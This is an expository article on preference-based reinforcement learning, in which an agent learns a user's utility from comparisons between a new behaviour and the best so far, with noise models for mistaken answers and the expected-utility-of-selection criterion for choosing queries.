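# Learning a user's preferences by comparing new behaviour with the best so far, and coping with mistaken answers

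## How an agent learns from comparisons with its best behaviour so far

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to act from a person's judgements about which of its behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in, and the agent searches for the way of acting that collects the largest total. Between 2011 and 2014, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, computer scientists at Université Paris-Sud, developed a series of methods that need no hand-written reward function. The agent shows the user one new behaviour, the user says whether it is better than the best one shown so far, and the agent uses the answer to decide what to show next.

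### From states to utilities

A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the cell a robot occupies on a grid. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving up or staying put, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. When the agent runs a policy, it passes through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_H. A *behaviour* is one such run as the user sees it. The same policy can produce a different behaviour each time, because motors slip and sensors make errors. A *reward* is a number assigned to a single state, while a *utility* is the user's own score for a whole behaviour. The agent never sees the utility, and the user may never have put it into words.

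Comparisons become usable once each behaviour has a numerical description. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), describe a behaviour by the vector

u = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … + γᴴφ(s_H),

where φ turns a state into a list of features, and the discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later steps count for less. With a small set of states, the natural choice for φ(s) is a list with a 1 in the place of state s and 0 everywhere else. The vector u then holds the discounted time that the run spent in each state. The user's utility is a weighted sum of these entries, U(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, so everything the agent has to learn about the user sits in the weight vector w.

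This linear form turns a statement about whole runs into a statement about single states. A visit to state j at step h adds γʰ to the entry u_j, and so adds γʰw_j to the utility. Summing along the run gives

U(u) = w(s₀) + γw(s₁) + γ²w(s₂) + … + γᴴw(s_H),

which is the discounted sum that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, with w_j as the reward for state j. Any guess about the user's weights is therefore also a guess at a reward function, and a standard algorithm such as policy iteration can compute a good policy for it. The utility of a policy is the average utility of the runs it produces. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no comparison, which is why Akrour and his co-authors fix the length of w at one.

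The vector u records how long the agent spent in each state but not the order in which it visited them. If a user wants the robot to stop at the charger before it goes to the door, no w can express that preference unless someone adds a feature for it.

### Why ask for comparisons at all

The original motivation came from swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots work together. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should do but not what each robot should do. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) likens the problem to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony completes a given task. The designer cannot write a reward for the individual robot. She also cannot demonstrate the target behaviour, because she can hardly take the place of a swarm robot and usually does not know the right behaviour. Simulation is of limited help because the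 computation it requires grows more than linearly with the size of the swarm, and small manufacturing differences between the robots make its results inaccurate. However, she can still watch two runs and say which came closer to the goal.

The case for comparisons also applies beyond swarms. Akrour (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that rewards often trade off conflicting objectives and that a slight change in them can alter behaviour a great deal, so designers end up tuning them by trial and error. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, order the ways of teaching an agent by the expertise they require. Attaching a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's own attempt, and finally ranking two attempts. Requiring less of the user leaves more work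 to the agent, which has to come up with behaviours worth ranking.

Learning from comparisons contrasts most sharply with inverse reinforcement learning, the usual approach when a user can perform the task but cannot write a reward for it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the user first demonstrates a behaviour that the agent takes to be optimal or close to it. The agent looks for weights under which the demonstration outscores the policies it has found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) point out in *APRIL* that both approaches alternate between learning a scoring function and learning a policy, and that both scoring functions can be linear in features. The approaches differ in the evidence they use. An agent using inverse reinforcement learning receives a complete good run at the outset, and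 usually also informed features such as a car's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian. An agent that learns from comparisons starts without a good run and receives one bit at a time about runs it produced itself. Its body can at least perform those runs, which is not true of everything a human teacher might demonstrate, and it may arrive at a solution that nobody had in mind.

### One round on a grid

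One of the problems on which Akrour and colleagues tested their 2014 method was a grid of 25 cells, where the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A move succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in the same cell, as a move into a wall always does. *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2013) shows a layout for such a grid in which each cell has a weight that the agent doesn't see. The goal, in one corner, has weight 1, and the weight halves with each step away from it, down to 1/256 in the opposite corner.

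This example uses invented runs on this grid and describes each by the plain share of time it spends in each cell. The best run so far spent 60% of its time in cell P, three steps from the goal, and 40% in cell Q, two steps from it, so its utility is 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.175.

1. The agent shows a challenger, which spends 20% of its time in P, 20% in Q and 60% in R, a cell right next to the goal. Its utility is 0.375.
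2. The user compares it with her memory of the best so far and answers "better". The margin z, the difference between the two utilities, is 0.2, but the agent only hears the one word.
3. The agent updates its model. The two vectors differ by −0.4 in P, −0.2 in Q and +0.6 in R, so the answer means that 0.6w_R > 0.4w_P + 0.2w_Q. In words: R is worth more than a weighted average of P and Q.
4. The challenger takes over as the best so far, since the old one lost.
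5. The agent chooses the next challenger, using a criterion that rates each candidate by the utility of whichever run the user would pick.

If the user never makes mistakes, the agent can discard every w that violates the inequality in the third step. If all directions of w are equally probable at the start, the first answer rules out exactly half of them. An agent that allows for mistakes keeps the weights that violate the inequality but lowers their probability by an amount that depends on its noise model.

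Suppose the next challenger reaches R and then moves to S, another cell two steps from the goal. It spends 20% of its time in P, 20% in Q, 10% in R and 50% in S. Its utility is 0.25, the user answers "worse", and the best so far does not change. The agent still learns that w_R > w_S.

What it has not learned is anything about the goal. Go back to the moment after the first answer and average all the surviving weight vectors. The average is positive for R, negative for P and Q, and zero for the other 22 cells, since nothing has been said about them. An agent that acted on this average alone would walk to R and park there, one step from a cell worth twice as much. It needs some reason to step onto cells of which it knows nothing, and much of the development after 2011 concerns what that reason should be. (The features make matters worse here. They contain no record of which cells adjoin, so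 the good news about R does not spread to its neighbours.)

The loop runs until the user stops it. Akrour and colleagues' 2013 and 2014 methods then return the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's posterior, its probability distribution over w after all the answers. The user may never have seen this policy in action. The methods do not return the best behaviour so far, which is only one run and may have been partly lucky.

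The procedure is much the same with a physical robot, but much more tedious. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It had to reach a second, stationary robot that had its lights on. They reduced the camera image to 16 states, fifteen for combinations of distance and direction and one for "nothing in sight". The robot ran each policy for 80 time steps. The user then triggered its front sensors for "better", its back sensors for "worse" or its side sensors for neither, and returned it to its starting position.

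### Where the agent searches and where it learns

The grid example leaves out a difficulty that shapes all of these methods. The user judges what the robot does, but the agent can only change the policy that produces this behaviour, and the relation between policy and behaviour is irregular. Akrour and his co-authors therefore work in two spaces. The agent searches the space of policy parameters, such as the weights of a neural network that maps sensor readings to motor commands, and learns the user's preferences in the space of behaviour features.

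RiverSwim, an artificial problem that Akrour and colleagues analysed in 2011, illustrates this irregularity. N states lie in a row, the policy prescribes left or right in each, and the agent starts at the left end and should reach the right end. The agent never gets past the leftmost state in which the policy prescribes left. Changing the policy beyond that state therefore has no effect on behaviour, whereas changing "right" to "left" near the start keeps the agent from getting far. A two-dimensional version, a 4 × 4 grid with four moves, has 4¹⁶ policies, more than four billion, but the behaviour features distinguish only 6,334 of them. Neural networks have the same problem in continuous form. A small change in one weight may make a robot turn right at an obstacle instead of left, which changes the rest of the run.

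Two policies with nearly equal parameters can thus deserve very different scores, so parameters give a model little basis for predicting preferences. The 2011 experiments support this. In a maze where a simulated robot had to reach the far end, a model trained on behaviour features needed 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the user's rankings without a learned model. The same kind of model trained on the network's 121 parameters was no faster than that search. The rankings came from a program that always ranked a run higher if it came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, except for ties when the difference was small. The results therefore support using behaviour features but don't show how people would have ranked the runs.

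The robot can build the features itself instead of relying on a designer. In the 2011 and 2012 methods, it logs its sensor and motor values at every step and groups similar readings into clusters. A reading that lies further than a set distance ε from every existing cluster starts a new one. Each behaviour is then described by the share of time the robot spends in each cluster, and earlier runs get a zero for clusters found later. This requires no knowledge of the task, though the number of clusters grows quickly as ε shrinks.

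Because the spaces are kept separate, the agent has no formula for finding a policy that produces the sort of behaviour it has chosen. It has to try policies and see what behaviour they produce.

### The 2011 method and its diversity term

Preference-based policy learning, the first method in the series, differs from the loop above because the user ranks each new behaviour against the whole archive of earlier ones. From these rankings the agent computes a single w with a ranking support vector machine. This algorithm looks for the shortest weight vector that orders every pair correctly by a margin of at least one, and adds a penalty for each pair that falls short of that margin. The agent keeps no distribution over w, so it has no measure of its uncertainty.

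That brings back the problem of the parked robot. A state that no run has visited gets weight zero, so the learned score gives the agent no reason to explore it. Akrour and colleagues added the reason by hand. The agent selects the policy that maximises J + αE, where J is the learned score and E measures how much the behaviour differs from the most similar one in the archive. To compare two behaviours, let a be the number of states that only the first visits, b the number that only the second visits, and c the number they share. Their difference is

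(a + b − c) / (√(a + c) · √(b + c)),

which equals −1 when both visit the same states and rises as they diverge. The weight α changes as learning goes on. It grows by a constant factor after a challenger that improves on its predecessors and shrinks by a smaller factor after one that does not, such that p failures cancel one success. The authors set p by experiment.

How well this works depends on the size of the problem. On the 4 × 4 grid, a search that looked for novelty and ignored the user's preferences found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, while preference-based policy learning took about 30. In the maze, preference-based policy learning did better, and novelty search did worse than even the search without a learned model. Exploring for its own sake works well in a small space, but in a large one the agent has to favour new behaviour that might matter to the user. The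 diversity term can't identify that behaviour because it only counts states.

### From 2011 to neural reward models

In 2012, APRIL (active preference-learning based reinforcement learning) replaced the weighted sum with the expected utility of selection, a criterion that Akrour and colleagues took from research on recommender systems and approximated to handle the two spaces. They also chose to compare each new behaviour only with the best so far, which spares the user a second viewing but somewhat limits the choice of questions.

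APRIL did not account for mistaken answers when choosing a question. Trials on a robot showed its designers that mistakes could not be ignored, and in 2013 they presented Interactive Bayesian Policy Search. This method keeps a full posterior over w and includes a noise model, an assumption about how likely a wrong answer is at a given margin. Programming by Feedback followed in 2014 and requires the agent to allow for the user's competence. Its experiments covered the 25-cell grid, balancing a pole, riding a simulated bicycle and Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot.

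In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, called the reward model, and had users compare short clips. According to Akrour, this scaled the idea up to Atari games but required some concessions. The agent picks pairs from a store of past runs instead of designing a behaviour for each question, as earlier agents did, and it estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among three networks with different starting values. Akrour says current deep methods need more than 500 answers, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods that generated their questions actively. The same family of techniques, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now used mostly to train large language models.

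### Few questions, and some of the answers wrong

Akrour and colleagues state two requirements for any such method. It should need only a few dozen judgements, because the user has to watch a run to make each one. It must also withstand wrong answers, which users give by mistake or because they lose interest when the behaviours shown are equally bad.

The e-puck experiment gave a small example of the second. In one run, the user answered the third comparison wrongly. The weight of "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, which led the robot's next policy astray, but the method recovered one round later. The task was easy, though, and the method included a noise model. Repeating every question would help protect against such errors, but a few dozen answers leave little room for this, and the fewer the answers, the more each wrong one matters.

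## Turning fallible answers into a belief about the user's utility

An agent that takes every answer as true can represent the user's possible preferences as a set of weight vectors w that gets smaller with each answer. At the start, the set contains every w of length one, which together form the surface of a sphere. Suppose the user prefers one behaviour to another, and let d be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. If the answer is correct, the margin w·d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … is positive. The points with w·d = 0 form a plane through the centre of the sphere, so the agent keeps the half where w·d is positive and discards the rest. The set of all w that agree with every answer so far is called the *version space*.

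After a wrong answer, the agent discards the half that contains the true w. In the first comparison on the grid, the best behaviour so far spent 60% of its time in P and 40% in Q, while the better challenger spent most of its time in R, next to the goal. If the user wrongly answers "worse", the agent concludes that w_R < ⅔w_P + ⅓w_Q.

Next, the agent shows a run that stays in R. The user correctly answers "better", so w_R > 0.6w_P + 0.4w_Q. This is compatible with the earlier inequality only if w_P > w_Q. The agent has therefore combined a wrong answer with a correct one and drawn a false conclusion about two cells the user was never asked to compare. The run in R is now the best so far. The agent then shows a run that stays in P, and the user correctly answers "worse", so w_R > w_P. But the wrong answer requires w_R to be less than a weighted average of w_P and w_Q, which is less than w_P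 because w_P > w_Q. No vector satisfies all three inequalities, so the version space is empty.

In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that users' answers probably contain errors, but they assume that the version space is never empty, because there are few comparisons relative to the number of features. This assumption is safe if no difference vector d is a combination of the others, since some w then fits any pattern of answers. But in that case, a non-empty version space is no evidence that the answers were correct. On the grid, the three comparisons involved only three cells, and three answers were enough for a contradiction. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, study recommender systems that keep such constraints and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. They consider the main limitation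 of this approach to be that it cannot deal naturally with noisy responses.

### Overruling an answer with slack

The ranking support vector machine in APRIL softens the constraints. It solves the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_t)

subject to w·d_i ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every answer i.

Here w can have any length. The *slack* ξ_i is the amount by which answer i falls short of the required gap of one between winner and loser. If the slack is between 0 and 1, w still orders the pair as the user did, but with a gap smaller than one, and if it is above 1, w reverses the user's answer. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalised, and Akrour and his co-authors used C = 100.

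For the three answers on the grid, the solution is w_R = 2/3 and w_P = w_Q = −1/3. The two correct answers have no slack and the wrong one has a slack of 1.6, so the solution reverses it. The solution after only the first two answers also reverses the wrong answer, but it is much worse because it still ranks P above R.

Slack therefore lets the agent recover from a mistake once enough other answers contradict it. But the agent still has only a single vector. The constant C is also not an error rate, so a designer who knows that a user gets one answer in ten wrong cannot convert that rate directly into a value for C.

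### Four assumptions about mistakes

The Bayesian methods of 2013 and 2014 replace the version space with a probability distribution. The agent starts with a uniform distribution over the sphere and applies Bayes' rule after each answer:

p(w | answers) ∝ P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × … × P(answer t | w).

Each factor is the probability, under the noise model, that a user with weights w would give this answer. The agent doesn't have to decide which answers were wrong, whereas *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters out suspect answers when training a neural reward model.

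Most noise models share an idea from economics, that the user acts on her utility plus a random error. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes this error as the share of utility that the analyst cannot observe. On this reading, an answer that looks like a mistake may reflect the user's true preference. For example, if she cares about the order in which the robot visits places and the features don't record it, some of her answers will contradict even the best w. The agent can't distinguish these answers from real mistakes.

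The four models below give the probability that the user prefers one behaviour to another, where z is the first behaviour's margin over the second. A positive z means the first behaviour is better.

The simplest assumption is a constant error rate, where the user picks the worse behaviour with a probability β that is below ½ and does not depend on z. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) uses a noise model of this kind, in which w affects the answer only through which side of the plane it lies on. This makes the update easy. The agent multiplies the probability of the half of the sphere that agrees with the answer by 1 − β and that of the other half by β, then rescales. The weakness of this model is that it makes the user as likely to confuse an excellent run with a terrible one as to confuse two nearly equal runs.

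In the Gaussian model, the error on the margin is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so P = Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a margin of one standard deviation, the user is right 84% of the time.

The Luce-Shepard model, also known as the Bradley-Terry or logistic model when there are two options, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γz)).

This model results from adding an independent error to each option's utility, drawn from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. A larger γ means a more reliable user. Viappiani and Boutilier calculate that the user makes a mistake about 27% of the time at a margin of 1/γ and less than 1% of the time at 5/γ. The model remains popular, according to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), though researchers disagree about whether its noise parameter should be constant or depend on the distance between the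 two options, for example so that only the position of the dividing plane matters.

Programming by Feedback uses a *ridge* model with a threshold δ:

- P = 0 if z ≤ −δ
- P = ½ + z/(2δ) if z lies between −δ and δ
- P = 1 if z ≥ δ

The chance of a correct answer rises in a straight line from one half at a margin of zero to certainty at δ. The same formula results from adding to the margin an error that is equally likely to take any value between −δ and δ. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) lists uniform errors alongside Gaussian, Gumbel and several other kinds, although it applies them to each option separately. (The 2014 conference poster by Akrour and colleagues gives the middle case as (1 + z)/2, which matches the published formula only if δ = 1.)

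### The ridge model when the threshold is unknown

The agent doesn't know δ. Akrour and colleagues therefore assume that δ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and an upper limit M, and average over these values. For a margin z between 0 and M, the average has two parts. When δ is smaller than z, the answer is certain to be correct. When δ lies between z and M, it is correct with probability ½ + z/(2δ). Adding the two parts gives

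P = (1/M) [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (½ + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2) ln(M/z) ]

= ½ + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z)).

For negative margins, |z| replaces z inside the logarithm, and the formula gives the probability of a wrong answer. At z = 0 the probability is ½. Margins above M count as M and margins below −M count as −M, so their probabilities are exactly 1 and 0, respectively.

Bayes' rule uses the margin implied by each candidate w, so the same pair can be a near tie under one vector and an obvious choice under another. If a rival vector gives the pair the same margin as the true w but in the opposite direction, a wrong answer has probability 1 − P under the true w and P under the rival. It therefore divides the odds of the true w against the rival by P/(1 − P).

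| Margin as a share of M | Probability of a correct answer | A wrong answer divides the odds of the true w by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.528 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.665 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.798 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.983 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 0.997 | 385 |
| 1 or more | 1 | infinity |

A later correct answer at the same margin multiplies the odds by the same factor, which fully restores them. Correct answers at smaller margins raise the odds less, and it takes four at a tenth of M to make up for one mistake at half of M. If both vectors imply the same margin for a pair, an answer about that pair has the same probability under both and leaves their odds unchanged.

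The three answers that emptied the version space are harmless here. With w scaled to length one, the true margins in these comparisons are 0.15, 0.24 and 0.28. If M is ½ and the true w and its opposite, −w, start at even odds, the wrong answer moves the odds to 4.9 to 1 against the true w. The first correct answer moves them to 2.3 to 1 in its favour, and the second to 38 to 1.

Akrour and colleagues noted in 2013 that the averaged ridge curve is S-shaped and very similar to the Gaussian one. The following table compares the chance of a mistake under the four models, with parameters chosen so that all four give the same chance at half of M.

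| Margin | Constant | Luce-Shepard | Gaussian | Ridge, averaged over δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1M | 7.7% | 37.8% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| 0.25M | 7.7% | 22.4% | 23.8% | 20.2% |
| 0.5M | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| M | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1.5M | 7.7% | 0.06% | 0.0009% | 0 |

The three models that take the margin into account make similar predictions for margins up to half of M, and with a few dozen answers it would be hard to tell which of them fits a user best. They differ at large margins. One wrong answer at a margin of 1.5M divides the odds of the true w by 12 under the constant model, about 1,700 under Luce-Shepard and about 108,000 under the Gaussian model. Under the ridge model, it rules out the true w.

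All three also assume that a comparison gets easier as the margin grows. This may fail when two behaviours have little in common. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* points out that answers can be unreliable for items that are very far apart, because the user has no common ground for comparing them, as well as for items that are very close. Distance between feature vectors is not the same as a difference in utility, but two behaviours can easily be far apart in both. The user may then make a mistake at a large margin, which is impossible under the ridge model.

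### A mistake beyond M

If the user makes a mistake on a pair whose true margin is M or more, the factor for that answer is zero under the true w. The posterior is a product, so the probability of the true w becomes zero and stays zero, however many correct answers follow. On the grid, the first margin was 0.15, so with M = 0.1 a mistake on the first pair would cause this problem.

This does not always harm the policy. Vectors close to the true one, for which the margin of the mistaken pair is slightly below M, keep a small probability, and later correct answers can raise it. If M is only a little too small, the agent may settle on a w that is nearly right. But if the mistake occurred at a margin far above M, all vectors near the true one are ruled out too.

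The obvious remedy is a large M. For behaviours described by shares of time and a w of length one, Akrour and colleagues show that no margin can exceed √2, so an M above √2 would rule out the problem. But a larger M also slows learning, because the agent draws less from every answer. At a margin of 0.15, a correct answer improves the odds of the true w over its opposite almost fivefold with M = ½, but only about twofold with M = √2. As an illustration, they suggest M = √2/2, under which the user never misorders a pair whose margin is more than half the maximum. For the e-puck robot they chose ½.

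They argue for the ridge model over the Gaussian and Luce-Shepard models partly because M is in the same units as utility, so a designer can ask how large a difference in utility has to be before the user is certain to notice it. The standard deviation σ and the parameter γ do not mark such a point.

The same property makes M hard to transfer from one task to another. The e-puck's discounted visits over 80 steps, with γ = 0.95, add up to almost 20, and they were rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, every margin would have been almost 20 times as large, and M = ½ would have left hardly any room for mistakes. The range of utilities matters too. With shares of time as features, the largest possible margin on the 25-cell grid is about 0.75, between a run that stays at the goal and one that stays in the opposite corner. An agent with M = 1 never treats an answer as certain there, while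 an agent with M = ¼ rules out mistakes on any pair that differs by more than a third of that maximum. M = ½ is therefore a poor guide to a user's competence unless one also knows the features and their scale.

The published simulations do not show what happens when M is too small. Akrour and his co-authors varied both the simulated user's true limit, M_E, and the agent's assumed limit, M_A, but M_A was always at least as large as M_E, so the simulated user could not make a mistake that the agent assumed was impossible. A human user could, and the 2014 poster reports that all the experts, including the authors, made mistakes.

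An alternative is to estimate the noise from the answers. *qEUBO* (2023) fits the noise level of a logistic model together with its other parameters, so nobody has to choose it by hand. With few answers, however, the estimate may be poor. Akrour and colleagues cite Brochu and colleagues, who learned users' preferences for computer-generated images and warned that such small datasets don't provide enough evidence to tune a model's parameters accurately. Averaging over δ avoids the estimate, but the designer still has to choose M.

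### One threshold or a new one for each answer

The formula above averages over δ separately for each answer, as if the user's threshold could change from one comparison to the next. If the agent instead assumed a single hidden threshold throughout, it would multiply the probabilities of all the answers for each value of δ, then average over δ.

Akrour and colleagues rejected the single threshold because one unusually large mistake can prevent the agent from identifying a utility that fits all the other answers. Suppose the user makes one mistake at a margin of 0.8M. Under the true w, the single threshold must then be above 0.8M, since a user with a lower one could not have made this mistake. This makes the user look unreliable on everything else too, so a correct answer at a margin of 0.4M has a probability of only 70 to 75% under the true w.

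There may be a rival vector under which the mistaken answer was correct, by a margin of 0.1M. The rival is compatible with a low threshold, at which the user is certain to answer correctly when the margin is 0.4M. If the user then gives ten correct answers on pairs to which both vectors assign a margin of 0.4M, the odds of the true w fall by a further factor of about 16, although both vectors rank all ten pairs correctly. If each answer had a separate threshold, these ten answers would leave the odds unchanged.

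The authors also had practical reasons for using a separate threshold. The task, the user's understanding of it, or her preferences may change during training, and several users may even take turns within one run. A separate threshold suits these cases better because one bad answer does not affect how the agent interprets the others.

This more cautious approach can slow down learning, as the authors acknowledge. The agent never learns how reliable a particular user is, so after thirty faultless answers it allows for as much error in the next answer as it did in the first. M is the upper limit under both options, so neither protects the true w against a larger mistake.

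### Computing the posterior with samples

The posterior has a simple formula for each w, but the agent needs averages over the whole sphere, which has one dimension per feature and no convenient grid. Akrour and colleagues approximate it with a large number n of sample vectors, drawn uniformly from the sphere at the start. Each sample has a share of the total probability, initially 1/n. After an answer, the agent

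1. computes the margin that each sample implies for the pair,
2. multiplies the sample's share by the ridge probability of the answer at that margin, and
3. rescales all the shares so that they add up to one.

The average of the samples, weighted by their shares, estimates the mean w. Since utility is linear in w, this single vector is enough to compute the expected utility of any behaviour.

The method gets worse as answers accumulate, because most samples end up with tiny shares and a few dominate the average. The *effective number of samples* measures this. It is 1/(ω₁² + ω₂² + … + ω_n²), where ω_i is the share of sample i, and it equals n when all the shares are equal and 1 when one sample has the entire share. On the grid, the method used 10,000 samples and replaced them whenever the effective number fell below 2,000. If the answers were error-free and each removed half of the remaining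 samples, this would happen after the third answer, when 1,250 were left. Noisy answers reduce the effective number more slowly, since they remove few samples outright.

The agent generates new samples with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits each region of the sphere in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk starts from the sample with the largest share. At each step, the agent draws a radius between 0.4 and 3, picks a random point within that radius of the current w and scales it to length one. Small radii keep moves local, and large ones let the walk reach any part of the sphere. The agent moves to the new vector if its posterior probability is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the current one. The walk takes 500n steps, or five million on the grid, and the agent keeps n of the points as new samples. These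 already reflect all the answers so far, so they start with equal shares, which only later answers change.

The walk only uses ratios of probabilities, so the agent never has to compute the total probability over the sphere. The walk also never moves to a vector with zero probability, so resampling can't bring back a w that a mistake beyond M has eliminated.

For the e-puck, with 16 features and only a handful of answers, 50,000 initial samples were enough without the Markov chain. More features make the approximation harder. Akrour and colleagues had already observed in APRIL that averages over a fixed 10,000 vectors become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

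*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm inspired by Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. The paper's agent starts with existing comparisons from a rater of unknown competence, then collects new ones because the existing set may not cover the behaviours that matter.

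## Scoring a candidate comparison by expected utility of selection

The posterior over w lets the agent estimate the utility of any behaviour, but which behaviour it should show next also depends on what the answers are for. Akrour and colleagues distinguish their goal from that of active ranking, in which a program chooses questions to learn a person's whole preference function. Their agent only has to find the best behaviour. On the 25-cell grid, an agent could use several questions to learn whether the user prefers the corner farthest from the goal or the cells next to that corner. The answers would not change its final policy, because a good policy keeps away from that corner.

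The value of an answer is therefore how much it improves the agent's final behaviour, regardless of how much it reveals about w. Expected posterior utility (EPU) measures this improvement directly but takes a lot of computation. Expected utility of selection (EUS) takes much less and, under conditions that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier worked out for recommender systems, leads to the same choice of comparison.

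### Two values for one comparison

Let EU(x) be the expected utility of behaviour x, averaged over the posterior, and let EU* be the highest expected utility of any behaviour. Suppose the agent asks the user to compare x and y, and write x ≻ y for the event that she picks x. Her answer changes the posterior, and with it the expected utility of every behaviour. EU(x | x ≻ y) is the expected utility of x after she has picked x, and EU*(x ≻ y) is the highest expected utility of any behaviour after that answer. The two criteria are

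EUS(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) · EU(x | x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ x) · EU(y | y ≻ x)

EPU(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) · EU*(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ x) · EU*(y ≻ x).

EUS is the expected utility of the behaviour the user picks. EPU is the expected utility of the best behaviour the agent could choose after hearing her answer, which may be one she has never seen. Since the agent could always choose the behaviour she picked, EPU is never lower than EUS.

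The *expected value of information* of a comparison is EPU − EU*, the improvement over what the agent could do without asking. EU* is the same for every comparison, so the one with the highest EPU also has the highest value of information. If the agent had only one question left, choosing the comparison that maximises EPU would be optimal.

The trouble is the maximisation inside the formula. To score a single pair, the agent has to find the best behaviour after each of the two possible answers. For a robot, Akrour and colleagues point out, that means solving two control problems for every pair it considers. EUS needs neither of them. If the user makes no mistakes, it reduces to

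EUS(x, y) = E[max(w·x, w·y)],

the average over the posterior of whichever utility is larger. An agent with 10,000 sample vectors computes the two utilities under each sample, keeps the larger one and averages the results, weighting each by the sample's share.

Using EUS instead of EPU saves a lot of time even when the options are catalogue items and there is no robot to control. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, timed both criteria on two datasets. With 187 items, an exact search took 1,815 seconds for EPU and 405 seconds for EUS. With 506 items, it took two weeks for EPU and two days for EUS. A local search based on the same theory, described below, took 0.15 and 0.05 seconds.

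### A gamble against a safe improvement

An example shows how the criteria differ from choosing the behaviour with the highest expected utility. The agent considers two hypotheses about the user equally likely. The best behaviour so far is worth 5 under both. Challenger A is worth 6 under the first hypothesis and 5 under the second. Challenger B is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second.

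A has a higher expected utility than B, 5.5 against 5, but B is the better challenger to show because the user will compare it with the best so far and keep whichever she prefers. If the agent shows A, she ends up with 6 or 5, an average of 5.5. If it shows B, she ends up with 10 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, she rejects B and keeps the best so far, which is worth 5, so the average is 7.5.

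Suppose the user gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. When B is worth 10, she picks it with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps the best so far, for an average of 9. When B is worth nothing, she keeps the best so far with probability 0.8, for an average of 4. The EUS of showing B falls to 6.5.

Its EPU falls slightly less, to 6.6. If the answer is "better", the first hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, and B is the best choice with an expected utility of 8. If the answer is "worse", that probability is 0.2. A then has an expected utility of 5.2 and the best so far has 5, so the agent would choose A, which the user has not seen. The average of 8 and 5.2 is 6.6.

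| | Expected utility | EUS, no mistakes | EPU, no mistakes | EUS, 20% mistakes | EPU, 20% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show A | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 5.4 | 5.85 |
| Show B | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

Under the second hypothesis, A ties with the best so far, and the values in the table are calculated as if the user then picks at random. If the agent asked nothing, it would choose A, with an expected utility of 5.5. So asking about B is worth 2 if the user makes no mistakes and 1.1 if she answers wrongly 20% of the time.

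The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so error-free EUS can also be written as

EUS(x, y) = ½[EU(x) + EU(y)] + ½E|w·(x − y)|.

The first part favours behaviours that are good on average. The second favours pairs with a large margin in either direction, which encourages the agent to try something new. In the 2011 method, the diversity term did this, and its weight α had to be set by a separate rule. EUS has no such weight, and it measures difference in units of utility. If every probable w gives two runs the same utility, the difference between them adds nothing to the score, even if they visit completely different states.

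This also gets the parked robot moving. In the grid example, after the first answer from a user who makes no mistakes, the best so far spends 60% of its time in R and the rest in P and Q. A run that stays in R has an expected utility of 0.129, and a run that stays in an unvisited cell has an expected utility of zero, but their EUS against the best so far is almost the same, at 0.130 and 0.123. The agent would still show the run in R first. Once the user has called it better, the agent tries an unvisited cell, which might be worth more, because another run in R would only equal the best so far.

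### Why the best pair to keep is also the best question

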